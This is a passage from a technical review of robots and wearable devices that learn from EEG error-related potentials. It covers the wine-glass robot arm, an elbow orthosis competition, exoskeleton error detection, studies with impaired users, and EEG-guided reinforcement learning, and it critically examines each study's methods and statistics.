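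The gaze program could also quickly lose what it had learned. It gave each possible shift a starting probability of 25 percent, then after each game changed that probability by 10 percentage points, before rescaling, for every time the shift had occurred. If the robot had made the same shift three times, a single false alarm could reduce its probability to zero. In some runs, players' guesses improved and then got worse, and the researchers suggest that these rapid updates may have been one reason.

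## How can an assistive arm learn a user's personal preferences?

Even when an assistive arm has the right target, such as a cup, it can reach it by many different paths. Error-related potentials (ErrPs) can help select the path a user prefers only if they depend on the user's own standards as well as on obvious faults. In 2019, Iwane and colleagues tested this by recording EEG while people judged the paths a robot arm took around an obstacle. Each participant decided which paths were bad, so the same path could count as an error for one person but not for another. The paths that participants judged bad by their own standards evoked ErrPs.

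The 2019 result shows that the response can reflect a person's own judgment, but it doesn't show that a device can learn how one person's judgments differ from another's. Several of the same researchers then built a system to learn these differences in the wine-glass experiments of Batzianoulis and colleagues.

### An arm with two settings

At each moment, the arm's controller calculated the velocity that would take the gripper straight to its target, then adjusted that velocity to avoid the obstacle. The adjustment depended on two settings. The safety margin *s* enlarged the obstacle in the controller's calculations by a factor of 1 to 1.5. The reactivity ρ, between 1 and 8, determined how early the arm began to turn.

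In a later analysis of the same recordings (2023), Iwane and colleagues give the formula. The controller multiplies the gripper's speed towards the obstacle by 1 − Γ^(−1/ρ) and its speed around the obstacle by 1 + Γ^(−1/ρ), where ρ is the reactivity and Γ is a measure of distance that equals 1 at the edge of the enlarged obstacle and grows with distance from it. Where Γ = 4, a reactivity of 1 gives factors of 0.75 and 1.25, so the arm turns slightly. A reactivity of 8 gives 0.16 and 1.84, so the arm almost stops approaching the glass and moves around it.

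To calibrate the decoder, each person watched about 400 paths with random settings, which took 40 minutes. When they let go of the joystick, the arm swung away from the glass. On average they accepted 295 paths and rejected 110.

People let go before anything had gone wrong. The team calls this "error expectation", meaning that the person foresees that the path will turn out badly. They let go about 1 second into the 3.7-second movement, and the decoder detected the brain response about 0.8 seconds later, when the arm was roughly level with the glass. That was too late to prevent a collision, but the robot could still use the detection to choose a better path next time.

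### From judged paths to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from examples of good behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. *Shared Control of a Robot Using EEG-Based Feedback Signals* describes an earlier use of this approach with ErrPs to infer a user's goal. Batzianoulis and colleagues used the approach to learn how the arm should move towards the goal.

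The examples usually come from an expert. In this system, the robot produced them itself and the user's EEG determined how much each one counted. The weight of path *i* was

*w*ᵢ = 1 − *P*(error),

where *P*(error) is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the person perceived an error. The program then went through four steps.

1. It described each point on a path by three numbers, or features. Each came from a bell-shaped function centred on the obstacle, with a different width, so together they showed how far away the point was.
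2. It modelled the reward as a Gaussian process, a method that assumes similar points have similar rewards. Leaving out a noise term, the similarity between two points with features *f* and *f*′ is β exp(−½ Σ λₖ(*f*ₖ − *f*′ₖ)²). The numbers λₖ determine how much each feature matters, and β sets the overall scale. The reward at a new point is **k**ᵀ*K*⁻¹**y**, where **y** contains the rewards learned at a set of reference points, *K* the similarities among those points, and **k** their similarities to the new point.
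3. It searched for the values of **y**, λ and β that maximised Σ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ, where *L*ᵢ measures how well the reward function fits path *i*. A path with a weight of 0.9 therefore counted three times as much as one with a weight of 0.3.
4. It adjusted *s* and ρ in small steps until the arm's path earned a reward as close as possible to that of the path it had inferred.

The area of high reward forms a ring around the glass because the features depend on distance from it. The calculation took about 13 seconds with three paths and 32 seconds with five.

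As a simplified example of how the weights work, suppose a path is described only by its closest distance to the glass, and its fit falls with the square of the difference between that distance and the preferred one. The best estimate of the preferred distance is then the weighted average of the paths' distances. The weights below come from one of the team's examples, but the distances are invented.

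| Path | Closest distance | Weight | Distance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 cm | 0.91 | 10.92 |
| B | 10 cm | 0.81 | 8.10 |
| C | 3 cm | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Total | | 2.07 | 20.07 |

The estimate is 20.07/2.07 = 9.7 cm. With equal weights it would be 8.3 cm, so the EEG moves the arm 1.4 cm farther from the glass. If the decoder missed the person's reaction to path C and gave that path a weight of 0.84, the estimate would fall to 8.4 cm and the EEG would make almost no difference.

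These weights can make the program ignore a bad path, but they can't push the arm away from it. If the first three paths pass at 2, 3 and 4 cm and each gets a weight of 0.1, the estimate is 3 cm, even though the person disliked all three. Similarly, the decoder gave low weights to four of one participant's first five paths, and the next path lay between those four and the one with a weight of 1.

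### What the arm learned

In the wine-glass task, learning started from scratch eight times for each person, four times with three random paths and four times with five. The team then counted how often people let go of the joystick while the arm used its learned settings. In the second task, the five other participants had the arm move objects among four positions.

| | Wine glass | Pick and place |
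|---|---|---|
| Paths corrected, random settings | 60 of 224 (26.8%) | 41 of 192 (21.4%) |
| Paths corrected, learned settings | 9 of 336 (2.7%) | 24 of 320 (7.5%) |

Both reductions were statistically significant, though only narrowly in the second task (*p* = 0.044). The path totals are slightly puzzling because the team says they cover all eight participants in one task and all five in the other, but the protocol it describes would produce exactly these totals from seven and four people.

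Starting the learning with three paths rather than five made no significant difference. Habituation probably doesn't explain the reductions, because people did not become less likely to let go during the 40 minutes of calibration.

The team also used the pick-and-place task to test whether the decoder worked beyond its training task. They calibrated it on left-and-right movements around a single obstacle, then used it while people moved objects to several places. Accuracy with continuous decoding did not differ significantly between the two tasks.

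The learned settings differed between people, though they overlapped. In each of four runs, the arm ended up passing closer to the glass for one participant than for another. Each person's learned settings were more like the ones they had accepted during calibration than the ones they had rejected.

### How much did the EEG contribute?

According to the paper's abstract, the robot learned from "less than five demonstrations". That count excludes the 400 paths used for calibration and applies to each situation separately. The pick-and-place task had eight situations, so it needed 24 starting paths.

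By the end of calibration, the computer also had 400 examples of settings that the person had accepted or rejected with the joystick. A program could have learned the person's limits directly from these, without EEG. The EEG is worth using only if the calibrated decoder keeps working with new objects, on other days, or after the user can no longer work a joystick. The pick-and-place task gives some evidence that it works with new objects, but the team did not test the other two conditions.

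The decoder's accuracy is difficult to judge because the paper's main text doesn't say whether the "classification accuracy" it reports is balanced. During learning, accuracy averaged 83 percent when the team classified the EEG at the moment people let go, and 70 percent with continuous decoding, which the robot would need in practice. But people accepted most of the paths. The team counted an average of 61 accepted and 11 rejected paths per person in the first task, and 88 and 18 in the second. A program that always answered "correct" would have been right 85 percent of the time in the first task and 83 percent in the second. If the paper reports plain accuracy, such a program would have done about as well as the decoder did at the moment people let go, and better than continuous decoding.

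The decoder was probably better than that comparison suggests. The team chose the alarm threshold using a measure that gives no credit for always answering "correct". Iwane and colleagues' 2023 analysis also reports an area under the curve of 0.86 for responses at the moment of release, where guessing gives 0.5. There is no comparable figure for continuous decoding.

Even an accurate decoder might have added little to the learning. The team reports no test of a program that weighted all paths equally, learned from the joystick alone, or used one cautious setting for everyone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the EEG.

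Averaging alone could explain much of it. Suppose the arm has one setting, with values spread evenly from the closest path to the widest, and a person rejects the closest 27 percent. The average of several random values usually falls near the middle, which the person accepts. The table compares a program that averages all the starting paths with one that averages only the accepted ones, unless the person rejected them all.

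| Starting paths | Rejected after averaging all paths | Rejected after averaging accepted paths | Rejected in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 2% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 4% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

In this model, rejections fall from 27 percent to 9 or 4 percent without any feedback. The experiment had even fewer rejections, so something beyond averaging probably helped. But in the pick-and-place task, the same calculation predicts about 4 percent for a plain average of three, lower than the 7.5 percent observed. The model is too crude to show that the EEG was useless, but it shows why the experiment needed a comparison without EEG.

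The joystick may also have influenced the learning directly. When someone let go of it, the arm swung away from the glass, and this detour became part of the path that the program learned from. Batzianoulis and colleagues write that the program used no input from the joystick, only the decoder's output and the robot's paths, but those paths included the detours. If every detour brought a rejected path to an acceptable distance, an equally weighted average of the paths would always be acceptable. The EEG weight could even work against the correction. It applied to the whole path, so a reaction to the dangerous first half also reduced the influence of the safe second half.

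The best evidence that the EEG mattered is that people whose decoders were more accurate corrected the arm less often during learning (correlations of −0.66 with continuous decoding and −0.77 with time-locked decoding). The team concludes that inaccurate weights led to worse paths. But if the accuracy measure does not give accepted and rejected paths equal weight, the correlation could arise without decoder accuracy affecting learning. For example, a decoder that recognises 90 percent of accepted paths and 50 percent of rejected ones is 88 percent accurate for someone who rejects 5 percent of paths, but 78 percent accurate for someone who rejects 30 percent.

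The recordings are public, so other researchers could rerun the learning program with equal weights and check whether the settings still fit each person just as well.

### A response to the path or to letting go?

When someone let go of the joystick, their hand moved, the assistive arm changed direction and its motor changed pitch. The decoder learned to recognise rejected paths from the half second after the release, so it might have detected any of these instead of the person's judgement.

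In the control experiment, where participants only watched, the operator never let go of the joystick, even if the arm hit the glass. Seven people took part, and the team could analyse data from six. Participants rated each path from 1 to 10 afterwards, and the team counted ratings of 1 to 3 as rejections. The average response to rejected paths was much the same with and without the joystick (correlation 0.87).

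This makes it unlikely that the whole response came from the hand or from the arm's change of direction. The match is less impressive than it looks because the team first shifted each person's two average curves in time to line them up, which raises the correlation. Some alignment was necessary because, without a joystick release, there was no exact moment to compare. The lack of a significant difference means little with six people. If the test compared their individual averages at the usual 5 percent level, a significant result would have required all six to differ in the same direction at more than 60 percent of the time points.

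Batzianoulis and colleagues also argue that a hand movement should change the mu and beta rhythms, between 8 and 30 cycles per second, whereas they mainly saw a rise in theta. The 2023 analysis weakens this argument because it found a rise in mu as well. The original decoder took its examples of rejected paths from about 1 to 1.5 seconds after the arm started and its examples of accepted paths from 1.5 to 2 seconds, so it could have learned to tell early brain activity from late. In the 2023 analysis, Iwane and colleagues avoided this problem by taking both from around the same time, and could still distinguish them well.

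### Taste or fear of a collision?

The team told participants to let go of the joystick if the arm was at risk of hitting the glass. Someone who let go early may have preferred wide paths, or may have thought a collision was likely.

In the control experiment, people rejected about 22 percent of paths when they used the joystick, but only 10 percent when they rated each path after it had ended. Some of the difference may come from the way the team converted ratings into rejections. But people may also have often let go of the joystick because they feared a collision, and no longer minded the path once the arm had passed safely. If so, an arm that learned from their reactions during the movement would be learning fears that might fade as they came to trust it.

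The task also let people reject a path for passing too close, but didn't instruct them to reject one for being too long. In the 2023 analysis they consistently accepted wide detours, so an arm that always took the widest path would probably have received very few corrections from anyone. A low number of corrections therefore doesn't show that an arm has learned what someone likes. A person who lets a close path continue may still prefer a wider one.

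The comparison between learned and accepted settings has a similar weakness, because a single cautious setting for everyone would also be closer to the paths each person accepted than to those they rejected. To show that the learning was personal, the team would need to compare each person's learned settings with the settings that other people accepted.

In the 2023 analysis, Iwane and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the judgements but not for the learned settings. For each of 17 people, they trained a simple model to predict which paths the person would reject, using each path's length and its closest distance to the glass. They trained the model on either the person's joystick responses or the decoder's output, then tested it on joystick responses from the same person or from other people.

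| Model trained on | Correct for the same person | Correct for other people |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick responses | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| EEG | 89.9% | 88.1% |

The models trained on a person's EEG predicted that person better than they predicted other people, by 1.8 percentage points (*p* = 0.02). This is the best evidence so far that ErrPs contain information about personal standards. The pattern of rejections inferred from someone's EEG also correlated more strongly with that person's actual rejections (0.65 on average) than with other people's (0.51).

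But the personal part is small, at 1.8 points, or about seven paths in 400. A model trained on another person's joystick responses was right 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for a model trained on the user's own EEG. In this task, a manufacturer could have predicted a new user's judgements about as well from someone else's joystick responses as from 40 minutes of the user's own EEG. The EEG result also depended partly on the joystick, because the researchers used each person's joystick releases to train the decoder and to choose which part of the recording to classify.

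People's responses can differ for reasons other than their preferences. Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues (2023) report in *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds* that ErrPs vary with the size of an error and with how well the person can perceive it. Two people who want the same distance from the glass could therefore respond differently because one judges distances better. Where a person sits could also matter, since Batzianoulis and colleagues believe that a participant's view of the arm affected how often the participant corrected it in the pick-and-place task.

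The results in *Decoding of error-related potentials in continuous feedback protocols* (Iwane, 2021) support the claim that EEG responses contain a little information about how close to an obstacle each person will let the arm pass. The paper's conclusion that the responses encode "individual preferences" is broader than these results support.

### Comparing two acceptable paths

To isolate personal preference, an experimenter could show people two safe paths and find out which they like better. Kolkhorst and colleagues came close to this, although the arm touched or dropped something in a minority of their videos. Eleven people watched pairs of videos in which an arm moved between the same two points by different routes, for instance on either side of an obstacle. They then saw a statement such as "Path 1 was better than path 2", which was wrong about half the time.

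The decoder identified the better path in 63 percent of comparisons using EEG recorded while people watched the paths. Adding the response to the statement raised this to 78 percent. The statement helped because people learned at a known moment whether the computer agreed with them. While watching, they formed their opinion gradually, and the middle two seconds of the movement were more informative than the first or last two.

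However, the team asked participants to judge which path was better by a reference path, not by their own preference. Everyone saw the same reference before each set of comparisons. Kolkhorst and colleagues explain that people might want a path the robot can't perform, and that the researchers would have no exact record of it to check the result against. Participants said that the reference matched their own preference in 78 percent of the sets, so the task was not entirely artificial. But the EEG showed how well a path matched an instruction, which someone can judge without caring about the result.

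To adapt the method to personal taste, a team could ask people to choose between pairs of safe paths, repeat each pair on several days, and keep only the pairs on which each person chooses consistently but people differ from one another. If a decoder could predict those choices, neither fear of a collision nor a standard that everyone shares would explain its success.

### From the wine glass to daily use

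The arm learned quickly partly because it had only two settings to learn. Batzianoulis and colleagues expect that adding more, such as speed or grip, would require far more examples and could make the feedback ambiguous, because an error response doesn't reveal which setting was wrong.

The obstacles also stayed in positions that the controller knew in advance. The controller planned only the gripper's path, so the team had the arm work from above the objects to keep its other parts from hitting anything. For safety, participants sat out of the robot's reach. An arm mounted on a wheelchair would be much closer to its user, which might make its errors more noticeable or its noise and movement more distracting.

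The team suggests that people who can't use a joystick could choose targets with an eye tracker. Calibration would still be a problem, because letting go of the joystick showed both that the person disliked a path and when they decided so. Ratings after each path could show whether the person disliked it but not when they decided, and some users would need help to give 400 ratings.

Later work has advanced robot learning from EEG more than personalisation. Both *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* and *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describe training robots with feedback simulated from a public set of EEG recordings. The recordings come from 12 people who watched a robot make mistakes, and the labels show whether the robot erred in each trial, not whether the person watching minded.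 A robot trained this way can learn to avoid common faults, but it can't learn an individual's preferences from these labels.

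## Does the method work when the user wears the device?

Users judged the wine-glass robot arm by sight because it was out of their reach. An orthosis (a support worn on a limb) or an exoskeleton (a powered frame worn on the body) moves the user's own arm or leg. If it pushes the wrong way, the wearer feels pressure on the skin and a joint bending against their will, but may see nothing unusual.

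Wearing the device also makes the EEG harder to interpret. A jolt can shift the electrodes and make the user's muscles tense, and motors close to the body add electrical noise. The brain responds to any sudden push or stretch, even a welcome one, so part of the response may be unrelated to a mistake. As with a smoothly moving robot arm, it can also be unclear when an error occurs, for example if an exoskeleton gives slightly too much support throughout a lift.

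Decoding EEG while the user wears the device is possible but difficult. In *Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (Mitra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), eight people tried to start and stop an arm exoskeleton by imagining movement. On average, they succeeded in 61.5 percent of attempts to start it and 64.5 percent of attempts to stop it, but these rates are for decoding deliberate commands, not error responses.

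### A jerk at the elbow

Kueper and colleagues built an elbow orthosis to study errors that people feel. It briefly reversed direction in a fifth of its movements. Eight healthy students wore it on the right arm. To start a movement, they pushed against the forearm support until the motor took over, then relaxed while it bent or straightened the elbow. They kept their eyes on a cross on the wall and squeezed a ball in the left hand whenever they felt a reversal. They noticed 471 of the 480 reversals, typically squeezing about 0.7 seconds later, and squeezed only five times when there was no reversal.

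In *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction*, Kim and Kirchner (2023) analysed the EEG from these sessions. Their decoder recognised 95.9 percent of the reversals and 99.2 percent of the correct movements. Balanced accuracy averaged 97.5 percent and was at least 93 percent for every wearer. The same laboratory's decoders had reached at most about 91 percent when people only watched the robots.

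However, the conditions were favourable. The computer had the time of each reversal, and the team trained and tested the decoder on recordings from the same session. They also left out trials in which the wearer missed a reversal or squeezed the ball by mistake. The reversals were easy to feel, always lasted a quarter of a second and came at almost the same elbow angle each time, so wearers could learn where to expect them.

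The decoder could also have recognised a hand movement instead of the reaction to the error. People squeezed the ball after reversals, usually within the one second of EEG that the decoder examined, and almost never after correct movements. Kim and Kirchner tested this possibility with two of the eight people.

| Person | Training sessions | Test sessions | Errors recognised | Correct movements recognised |
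|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Squeeze | Squeeze | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| A | No squeeze | No squeeze | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| B | Squeeze | Squeeze | 88.9% | 98.2% |
| B | Squeeze | No squeeze | 100% | 82.7% |
| B | Squeeze | Delayed squeeze | 53.3% | 96.2% |

Person A's results show that a decoder can do just as well without any squeeze. Person B's decoder, trained on sessions with squeezes, still caught every error when there were no squeezes, although it raised more false alarms. The poor result for delayed squeezes is harder to explain. Person B waited about 4.5 seconds before squeezing, and the added task of holding back a response may have changed the EEG. The last two rows also come from only three short runs each.

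Neither check rules out that the decoder detected the jolt rather than the mistake. Every reversal stretched the wearer's muscles and pressed on the arm, and no correct movement did. To tell the two apart, the experiment would also need some equally abrupt movements that the wearer had asked for.

The shape of the response leaves the same doubt. Kueper and colleagues examined one participant's EEG and mainly saw a P3b, a large positive wave that follows rare events a person is watching out for. In an earlier version of their paper, they suggested that the reversals might have been too simple to evoke an error-related potential, or that the P3b might have hidden it. Kim and Kirchner then averaged the EEG of all eight people and found the usual sequence for a machine's error, with negative waves at about 250 and 600 milliseconds and a positive one in between, though the positive wave was unusually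 strong. The recordings show that EEG can reveal when someone has felt a fault, but not how much of the signal reflects disapproval.

### From recordings to live detection

In 2023, a public competition used the orthosis, as Chari, Kueper and colleagues describe in *IntEr-HRI Competition* (2024). Teams had to search the continuous EEG for the moments when the orthosis reversed. In the first stage, they trained their programs on eight labelled runs from each of the eight wearers and searched two unlabelled runs. The organisers added up the time between each detection and the true start of a reversal, counting a full second for any detection that came too early or more than a second late. Six teams registered, and three did well enough to reach the final.

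In the final, the organisers streamed EEG to the teams over the internet while one of the eight wearers used the orthosis again. The teams knew which wearer it would be but had no new recordings for calibration. Each of the four runs had 30 movements, five of them with a reversal. The wearer squeezed a ball after errors in two runs and did not respond to them in the other two.

Two of the three teams failed to detect a single error. The results of the winning team were as follows.

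| Run | Errors detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With squeeze, first | 2 of 5 | 1 | 68.3% |
| With squeeze, second | 4 of 5 | 1 | 88.3% |
| No squeeze, first | 2 of 5 | 0 | 70.0% |
| No squeeze, second | 4 of 5 | 0 | 90.0% |

The winner's balanced accuracy averaged 79 percent, whereas the three finalists had averaged about 90 percent when they validated their programs on the earlier recordings. Its official score was 0.805 out of 1. Balanced accuracy counted for 70 percent of that score and speed for 30 percent, so the score isn't the share of errors the program found. A program that never raised an alarm would still earn 0.35 for its balanced accuracy.

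The winning program caught 12 of the 20 errors, and 12 of its 14 alarms were correct. A device could act on such alarms with some confidence, but it would miss many errors. The program caught six of the ten errors with the squeeze and six of the ten without, which supports Kim and Kirchner's view that the hand movement matters little. But with only 20 errors from one person, the program's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent.

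Chari and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the weak EEG signal and its changes between sessions. Several conditions changed at once in the final, where the programs ran on a new day, on live data and without recalibration. A short calibration before one of the runs would have shown how much of the drop came from the new session.

### When other sensors can detect the fault

The orthosis reversed because the experimenters had programmed it to, so its motor sensor could have detected every fault. EEG would be more useful if a device moved smoothly but did something its wearer didn't want. A study of a soft exosuit, a sleeve with an air tube that helps the elbow bend, makes it possible to compare EEG with other sensors.

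In *Neuro-cognitive assessment of intentional control methods for a soft elbow exosuit*, Tacca, Nassour and colleagues (2022) asked five healthy people to steer an on-screen cursor along a path by moving the arm in the suit. The suit estimated how much help they needed from either the elbow's angle or arm muscle activity. In some blocks, the team programmed it to make errors on 30 percent of the steps, either adding unneeded help or withdrawing the help it was giving. They then trained separate programs to recognise these errors from three kinds of signal.

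| Signal | Steps classified correctly |
|---|---|
| EEG | 76.6% |
| Speed of the elbow | 77.5% |
| Muscle activity | 68.7% |

The elbow sensor did about as well as the EEG and needs no cap or gel. All three figures are less impressive than they look because they are plain accuracy scores. Unless the team balanced the trials before testing, a program that always answered "no error" would have scored 70 percent.

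Tacca and colleagues acknowledge that they also can't separate participants' reactions to feeling an error from their reactions to seeing it, because an error in the suit moved both the arm and the cursor. Some participants also stiffened their arms or hurried through parts of the task to limit the effect of the errors. Unlike someone watching a robot, a wearer can resist the device, and this changes the error while the brain is responding to it.

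When the suit helped as intended, the average EEG response was almost identical to the response without help. Ordinary assistance therefore did not seem to trigger error responses by itself, which is encouraging for everyday use.

### Stopping and starting a walking exoskeleton

In *Characterization of error-related potentials during the command of a lower-limb exoskeleton* (2025), Soriano-Segura and colleagues in Elche, Spain, tested error detection in people walking with a leg exoskeleton. They recorded EEG from six healthy people starting to walk and six stopping, and three people took part in both experiments. The walkers used crutches, and a helper behind them kept them balanced.

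In the stopping experiment, coloured tape divided the route into two-metre zones. Participants had to relax and keep walking in some zones and imagine stopping in the others. They believed their imagination controlled the exoskeleton, but the experimenters had decided in advance where it would stop. Before each stop, two wristbands vibrated for two seconds. The vibration signalled a correct stop in a stopping zone and a mistaken one in a walking zone.

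The decoder used the first 1.5 seconds of EEG after the vibration began. It ran on EEG-Inception, a deep neural network that applies filters of several lengths to the signal in parallel. Errors were scarce, so the team created extra training examples by averaging sets of three real error recordings. They trained the network on data from all participants, except for one session from one participant, which they kept for testing.

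| | Starting to walk | Stopping while walking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with equal numbers of errors and correct actions | 90.4% | 88.0% |
| Errors recognised | 95.2% | 94.5% |
| Correct actions mistaken for errors | 14.4% | 18.5% |
| Range of false-alarm rates between people | 0–39% | 0–39% |

An older combination of three classifiers recognised 73 percent of errors in the starting experiment, with 41 percent false alarms. The network did much better on the same recordings, and walking reduced its accuracy only slightly.

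Unlike in the orthosis study, the decoder could not succeed just by detecting a touch, because the wristbands vibrated in the same way whether the stop was right or wrong. But participants were relaxing before every wrong stop and imagining a movement before every correct one, so the network could have learned to tell the stops apart by recognising the imagined movement. Imagining a movement, like making one, changes the mu and beta rhythms, which are mostly faster than the error response. Soriano-Segura and colleagues found that the network raised more false alarms when they removed the higher frequencies. This may be because it was partly detecting imagined movement, although the higher frequencies could also carry information about the error.

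The wristbands also make detection easier by marking the moment when the wearer can tell what the exoskeleton is about to do. Their two-second warning leaves time to cancel an unwanted stop, because the computer needs 1.5 seconds of EEG and up to 0.2 seconds to process it. If the exoskeleton stopped without warning, the wearer would already be standing still when the decoder produced a result. However, some participants had trouble noticing the vibration because walking with crutches took so much of their attention.

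A false alarm leaves the wearer standing when they want to start walking, but it keeps the exoskeleton moving when they want to stop, which could be dangerous near a staircase or a road. At the average rate in the stopping experiment, the system would cancel 18 or 19 of every 100 stops that the wearer wanted. A designer could let the system cancel a start but give the wearer a separate way to stop that no brain signal can cancel.

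### People with injuries and other impairments

All the wearers in these error-detection studies were healthy, and most were young. Evidence about the people who might need such devices comes from experiments with screens and robot arms, not with devices they wore.

In the Graz group's live test with a robot arm, half of the eight participants with spinal cord injuries had no clear error response. The injured participants' negative wave reached −2.4 microvolts on average, compared with −5.5 in the able-bodied participants. Lopes-Dias and colleagues doubt that the injury itself weakened the response, because the other four had responses much like those of the able-bodied participants. They suggest that depression, anxiety or medication may have played a part, but did not assess these. According to their paper, *Differences in Characteristics of Error-Related Potentials Between Individuals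 With Spinal Cord Injury* (Keyl, Schneiders and colleagues, 2019) compared 11 injured people with 11 matched controls and found that the injured people's responses were similar in shape but smaller. The Graz participants all had enough arm function to steer the robot by hand, so they don't represent people who can't move their arms.

Mondini, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2024), in *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured*, included one man who could move only his eyes and, slightly, his head and face. Their system combined three decoders, which detected when a person tried to reach, estimated the path of the attempted arm movement, and looked for error responses. Participants used it to make a cursor follow a moving trace on a screen. In about 30 percent of the trials, the cursor suddenly turned 90 degrees off course and returned to the trace if the system detected an error response.

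The man had no clear error response during calibration, so the team could not train an error decoder for him. They trained decoders for the 12 able-bodied volunteers, but in live use these recognised only 36 percent of the errors. Decoders trained on shuffled labels could reach about 45 percent by chance, and only three volunteers' decoders did better than that. The training data contained only 22 errors per person, and the session lasted about four and a half hours.

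The other decoders may also have made the errors less noticeable. When the EEG had full control, the correlation between the cursor's path and the trace was only about 0.14. If the cursor is already wandering, the user has little reason to react to another wrong turn. Combining brain control with error detection is harder than the separate results suggest, because poor control constantly creates errors that the experimenters haven't labelled.

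Results were better in a simpler task. In *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities*, Usama, Niazi and colleagues (2022) asked people to attempt hand and foot movements, then showed them a green tick or a red cross that supposedly indicated whether a computer had recognised the attempt. The computer actually recognised nothing, and 30 percent of the symbols were crosses.

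| Group | Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy | 10 | 84% |
| Amputation | 8 | 87% |
| Stroke | 25 | 85% |

Usama and colleagues tested equal numbers of ticks and crosses, so guessing would give about 50 percent accuracy. However, they analysed the recordings afterwards and discarded noisy trials, which a live system would have to handle. The decoder may also have picked up the visual difference between a green tick and a red cross. In people with cerebral palsy, electrodes over the back of the head, where the brain processes vision, were enough for 78 percent accuracy, though the team thinks the error response may have spread to those electrodes.

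The results make it likely that many people with these conditions produce a usable response to clear feedback, but they are less informative about therapy with a moving device. Lopes-Dias and colleagues mention a study by Kumar and colleagues of rehabilitation movements after stroke, in which individual participants' responses were not very clear.

### Artificial limbs

The eight amputees in Usama and colleagues' experiment imagined moving their missing limb and watched a screen, without wearing a prosthesis. Searches of PubMed and arXiv found no study in which an amputee wore an artificial limb while researchers used a decoder to look for error responses to its movements. Iturrate and colleagues' 2015 study has "neuroprosthetics" in its title, which can give a different impression, but its volunteers were able-bodied and watched robot arms.

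This gap is part of a wider one. *Variability in Grasp Type Distinction for Myoelectric Prosthesis Control* (2024) reports that most EEG research uses able-bodied participants and that little of it addresses the control of conventional myoelectric hands. These hands respond to signals from the remaining muscles and are the most common type of powered hand for people who have lost part of an arm.

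Results from an orthosis may not carry over to an artificial hand. A person wearing an orthosis feels its movement through their own skin, muscles and joints. Someone with an artificial hand feels mainly the socket where it attaches, and usually has to watch the fingers to know whether they have closed. They may notice an error later, or miss it if they are looking elsewhere. The muscle signals that control the hand could also interfere with the EEG when the wearer tenses the arm to correct a bad grip.

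### What happens after a detection

Detecting a fault helps the wearer only if the device then does something about it. The experiments differ in what followed a detection.

| Study | Device | Effect of a detection |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kirchner | Worn elbow orthosis | None, analysed afterwards |
| Chari and colleagues | Worn elbow orthosis | None, although detection was live |
| Tacca and colleagues | Worn elbow exosuit | None, analysed afterwards |
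| Soriano-Segura and colleagues | Worn leg exoskeleton | None, analysed afterwards |
| Usama and colleagues | Screen | None, analysed afterwards |
| Lopes-Dias and colleagues | Robot arm on a table | The user regained control in that trial |
| Mondini and colleagues | Cursor on a screen | The cursor returned to its path in that trial |

No device in the table changed its later behaviour because of an error response. The robot arm and the cursor corrected a single mistake, but the next trial still followed the experimenters' plan. In the four studies of worn devices, error responses didn't lead to any correction.

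They also gave the device no personal preferences to learn. No one wants an orthosis to jerk backwards, so detecting a reversal doesn't show how much support a wearer likes. An experimenter could study that by varying the orthosis's speed or support within a comfortable range, much as the robot arm varied its distance from the wine glass. The device would adjust these settings using the wearer's EEG responses. The wearer would then compare the learned settings with random ones and with settings learned from the force of their arm against the support. The second comparison matters because an orthosis can already measure that force, and a wearer who dislikes a movement will often push back.

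## Can EEG feedback train robots on complex tasks?

In the experiments so far, the robots that learned from live error responses only moved between 9 or 13 positions, or matched three or four gestures to actions. An arm that has to grasp a can and carry it between obstacles can move in endless ways at every moment, so it can't keep a separate score for each movement. Deep reinforcement learning handles such tasks with a neural network, which applies what it learned in one situation to similar ones. This takes a lot of practice, often hundreds of thousands of steps.

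A person can't practically judge 150,000 steps. At one action every 1.5 seconds, a common pace in these studies, a 25-minute session yields 1,000 judgements, and judging all the steps would take more than 60 hours.

The task itself can supply a reward without anyone watching, but this reward is usually sparse, meaning that the robot earns or loses something only when it finishes or crashes. An untrained robot may never finish by chance, and then it has no success to learn from. A dense reward also pays for progress along the way, but someone has to design it for each task. Researchers have therefore tried to make a small amount of EEG feedback go further, often by combining these methods:

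- They train a model to predict the person's judgements, and the robot consults the model instead of the person.
- They use the judgements only early in training, until the robot succeeds often enough to learn from the task's own reward.
- They add the judgements to the task's reward as a bonus or penalty, which is called reward shaping.

### A thousand judgements from one session

Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated wheeled robot to cross a cluttered area of 11 by 12 metres. At each step it could move forward 30 centimetres or turn 30 degrees left or right. It earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for a collision and lost 1 for any other step. The best route took 17 to 19 steps, and a robot moving at random seldom finds it.

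Seven people each watched about 600 random actions so that the team could calibrate an EEGNet decoder. They then watched the robot for another 25 minutes and gave 1,000 live judgements through their EEG. A small neural network learned from these judgements to predict whether the viewer would approve of an action in a given situation. The robot took the action with the highest predicted approval.

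After that session, the robot practised alone and learned from the task's reward. At first the approval model guided the robot in 80 percent of its attempts, and this share fell steadily to zero by halfway through training. The EEG feedback only helped the robot reach the goal often enough to learn that doing so brought a reward, and never changed what the robot was rewarded for.

The method worked for five of the seven people, whose decoders were 60 to 67 percent accurate. It failed for the other two, whose decoders were 56 and 57 percent accurate. If only one of the three actions was right at each step, a decoder that always output "error" would be 67 percent accurate for a robot moving at random. The five decoders must have provided more useful feedback than that, because a robot can't learn which action is right if every action is labeled an error.

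Switching from the approval model to the task's reward protects the robot from EEG decoding errors, but it also tends to remove the user's preferences. Suppose a user wants the robot to keep well away from the furniture. The approval model may steer it along a wide path at first, but the task's reward subtracts a point for each extra step, so later training shortens the path again.

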